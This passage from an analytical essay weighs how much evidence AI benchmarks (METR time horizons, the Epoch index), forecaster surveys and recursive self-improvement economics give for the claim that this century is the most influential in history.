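There are two reasons to discount MacAskill's list, however. The first is that he recalled successes in hindsight, and nobody had written down in advance which predictions would count. With the figures above, an unreliable method is seven times as likely to fail as a reliable one, so each failure removes 2.8 bits of evidence. Two forgotten failures would cancel most of the evidence from the four successes, and three would outweigh it. If we know only that at least four predictions out of ten came true, the evidence amounts to 1.5 bits, because an unreliable method would do that well 35% of the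 time (own calculations). Forecasts about technology do fail, as those on green hydrogen did in the persuasion tournament.

The second discount is for dependence. The predictions came from overlapping groups of people, and two of the four concern the same pandemic. They may also all reflect the same habit of trusting steep trends to continue. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the four successes count as 2.1 independent ones and provide 3.3 bits of evidence. The winning bets add little evidence if they paid off because the same trends continued.

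| Track record | Bits for the method's reliability | Most bits its arguments can provide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 |
| At least four successes in ten | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Four successes, correlation of 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Four independent successes | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| An endless run of successes | no limit | 6.6 |

The figures are my own calculations. The bottom row stops at 6.6 bits because even a reliable method gets one in a hundred questions like this wrong.

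That 1% is doubtful because events settled all four of MacAskill's cases within a few years, whereas nobody can check a claim about the relative importance of distant centuries. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. MacAskill's record is therefore much better support for the inside view on when powerful AI will arrive than on whether any later century will matter as much.

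Anyone who argues from track records must also count the records of those who disagree. Superforecasters have a scored record, which is a more formal test than MacAskill has faced. He can reply that the experts beat the superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, though that result probably provided only about 2 bits of evidence.

### The measurements in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. METR estimates both from over a hundred software tasks.

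The 80% horizon was an hour and a half in April 2026. It reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, when METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On 20 November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

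Statisticians and critics have found weaknesses in the time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. The tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's estimates of human working time would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

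With a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about five months (own calculation). If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time itself might be wrong, which could matter more. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because a machine has to mark the answers, while real work is messier. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show much shorter time horizons than METR's. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the benchmarks measure real progress, but not in the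 ability that matters most here.

Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on many more tests. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. A model gains more for doing well on harder benchmarks. Researchers can therefore use the index to compare models of different generations, even after the newer ones have reached full marks on the older tests.

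The most dramatic figures come from the laboratories themselves. METR investigated research at Anthropic for eleven weeks and reported on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of it to AI's own contribution to research. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive.

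These figures have weaknesses. The score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, and the productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's statement that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted. He also notes that the results for public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when one includes models that outsiders cannot test.

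### One fact, measured many times

These measurements overlap too much to be treated as three separate items of evidence. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes the horizons directly from METR. Epoch AI includes them among the benchmarks whose agreement it has studied, and says that those benchmarks are inputs to its index. Anthropic measures its own acceleration on a version of the same index. All three measures largely follow the same few families of models.

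Epoch AI also finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of the benchmarks, so a model near the top on one is usually near the top on another. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component accounts for about half the variance. It gives every listed benchmark a positive weight, and most of the weights are similar, so it looks like general capability. The second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the highest-scoring models are all versions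 of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components look like noise.

Both results probably overstate how much the abilities have in common. As Epoch points out, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate strongly whatever they measure. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch filled the gaps in the component analysis with estimates from similar entries, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

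The formula for the effective number of items should use the correlation between *errors*. It would therefore be wrong to use the benchmarks' correlation of 0.73, which would count the 17 benchmarks as 1.3 (own calculation). Two good thermometers agree because both are right, and the benchmarks may likewise be highly correlated because they all track something real.

Because the benchmarks agree, it is nearly certain that AI models have become much more capable in a short time. But this fact counts as evidence only once. Suppose that progress this fast is five times as likely if transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as industry or farming did) arrives by 2040 as it is if it doesn't. The fact then provides 2.3 bits of evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Forty-one benchmarks that support that conclusion only by establishing this fact provide at most 2.3 bits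 together (own example).

To learn more from the benchmarks, we would need to know why their scores rise together. Epoch describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce about the same scores. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes the related point that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has.

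The distinction matters for forecasts because in the contingent world every score depends on continued spending, so a fall in investment would slow progress on all of them at once. A forecaster who extends METR's trend and another who extends Epoch's index both assume that money and computing power will keep growing, and both will be wrong if they don't. Like witnesses who could share the same error, the two forecasts together are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

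METR's finding about Anthropic is the most independent of the measurements in this respect, because METR attributes the acceleration to AI's help with research and not to faster growth in computing. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Reasons to expect it later

Most forecasters expect powerful AI later than MacAskill does. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's strict definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

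The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens before 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% closer to 2057 than to 2050 (own calculation, which treats the medians as one person's forecast).

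The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert forecast that METR's 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos came within about twenty minutes of that before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. The superforecasters have also moved towards MacAskill's view since he spoke. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts.

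A different kind of doubt comes from economics. The possibility that concerns MacAskill most is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power:

return to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

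The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they estimate it at about 1. They estimate the third at about 6.5, from the slope of Epoch's index against computing power. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' gain from AI has been about 9% for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not show that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loop is not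 yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

The estimate may already be out of date. In November, Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Mythos 5. If the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, that doubling exceeds the threshold (own calculation). This takes the self-reports at face value and ignores that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. But it shows how uncertain the 9% is, and two of the paper's authors agree. In a note on their work (METR, 2026), they describe the calibration as "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

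Cunningham and colleagues also list reasons an acceleration might not last. Better algorithms may work only with more computing power, and the world may not be rich enough to keep paying for it. The easy improvements may run out. AI could also become very good at improving its scores on research benchmarks without gaining the taste and vision needed for broader progress. This fits METR's finding that models lag on judgement.

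Earlier forecasts of an acceleration were cautious. In August 2025, METR (2025) ran a small pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. A near doubling at one company is not the same thing, but it has come early in the period.

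Toby Ord, whose rule for setting priors favoured the hypothesis most, is more doubtful about the extreme version. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each trip around the loop takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this, so a very fast transition remains possible.

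### From "AI is near" to "this is the most influential time"

All these measurements and forecasts concern when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. The hinge of history hypothesis needs more than that. If A is the claim that transformative AI arrives this century and H the claim that this century is the most influential, then

P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not-A) P(not-A)

If the second term is small enough to ignore, P(H) cannot exceed P(H | A), the probability of H if A is true, however likely A becomes.

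The experts' 80% is for general intelligence on the institute's definition, which is not quite the same as transformative AI, but it will do for a rough calculation. At 80%, the link has to be 12.5% to make the hypothesis 10% probable. If further progress made AI this century certain, the same link would raise the hypothesis's probability to 12.5%, a gain of only 0.36 bits (own calculations). Even forecasters who disagree with MacAskill about dates have already accepted most of what AI timelines can contribute to a claim about the century.

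The link depends on at least three further conditions: the effects of the transition last, some people alive now can change them, and no later time offers more good per unit of resources. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the link has a probability of 1 in 8, exactly the 12.5% needed (own example). Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about any of these conditions.

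Evidence about the speed of the transition helps show how influential the period would be. MacAskill imagines a century of technological progress in ten years, with people making decisions no faster than they do now. If the last hundred years had been compressed like this, three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Choices made in such a decade might have lasting effects because nobody would have time to correct them. If the feedback loop is weak, AI may be more like electricity, which changed the world without determining its long-term future. Work on feedback loops is therefore relevant to whether AI would make this time unusually influential, as well as to when the transition will happen.

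Rapid change also makes the second condition less likely to hold because, as MacAskill argued in 2020, it makes long-term plans unreliable. A decade in which governments cannot keep up could be the most *important* in history and still give most people less influence than they would have had in a slower decade.

The institute's panel also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which gives another rough guide to the link. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. An impact as large as agriculture's would not be enough to make this the most influential time, at least on MacAskill's view, since he thinks people have more influence today than when farming began. The 11% is close to his target of 1 in 10, but it is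 a forecast of how large AI's effects will be, not of how much a donor could do about them, so the probability of the hypothesis by this route should be lower.

### When a donor can do most

Dates matter much more for claims about a single decade. MacAskill's point about investment could distinguish this decade from its neighbours, which growth and population could not. AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, and this limit is as firm as the limits on growth, because no industry can exceed the whole economy. If the fast-growth era lasts 100 centuries, it contains 1,000 decades. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the era's most influential decade is the one in which AI expands gains 6.6 of the 10.1 bits needed to reach 10% for this decade (own calculation). As before, the result depends mostly on the assumed 10%. Railways and electricity also had decades of expansion,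 and few people would now call any of those decades the most influential in history.

MacAskill has since examined how much people can achieve if AI arrives at different dates. He and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note that they describe as rough. In these scenarios, AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each scenario, they estimate *leverage*, the expected impact of a given effort if that scenario comes true. Leverage is close to influentialness, except that it allows for resources that grow in the meantime.

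There are two ways to have an impact. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes control from humans, and its value is

reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

The other is to improve a future in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup by a few people who control AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

People often say that short timelines offer more leverage, because the risk of a takeover is higher and few people are working on it. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but think other factors matter too. If automation comes later, donors have more time to build up money and knowledge, and institutions have more time to prepare, but authoritarian countries are also more likely to control much of the future. Overall, MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more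 if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045.

Suppose a donor can reduce the risk of a takeover by 1.2 percentage points if automation comes in 2027, and by 1 point if it comes in 2035. If the later future is worth 40% more, the smaller reduction is worth more, because 1 × 1.4 is greater than 1.2 (own example). MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that well-informed researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage on short timelines. Donors probably have more leverage on medium timelines, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

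All three dates fall within the lifetimes of most people alive today, so none of this counts against MacAskill's version of the hypothesis. But the hypothesis depends on how the arrival of AI compares with what might happen in later centuries, and the note does not make that comparison. Forethought, where MacAskill now works, lists nineteen of his articles and series from August 2025 to June 2026. Most are about AI or improving the long-term future, and none of their titles suggests a new estimate of the probability he once put at between 0.1% and 1%.
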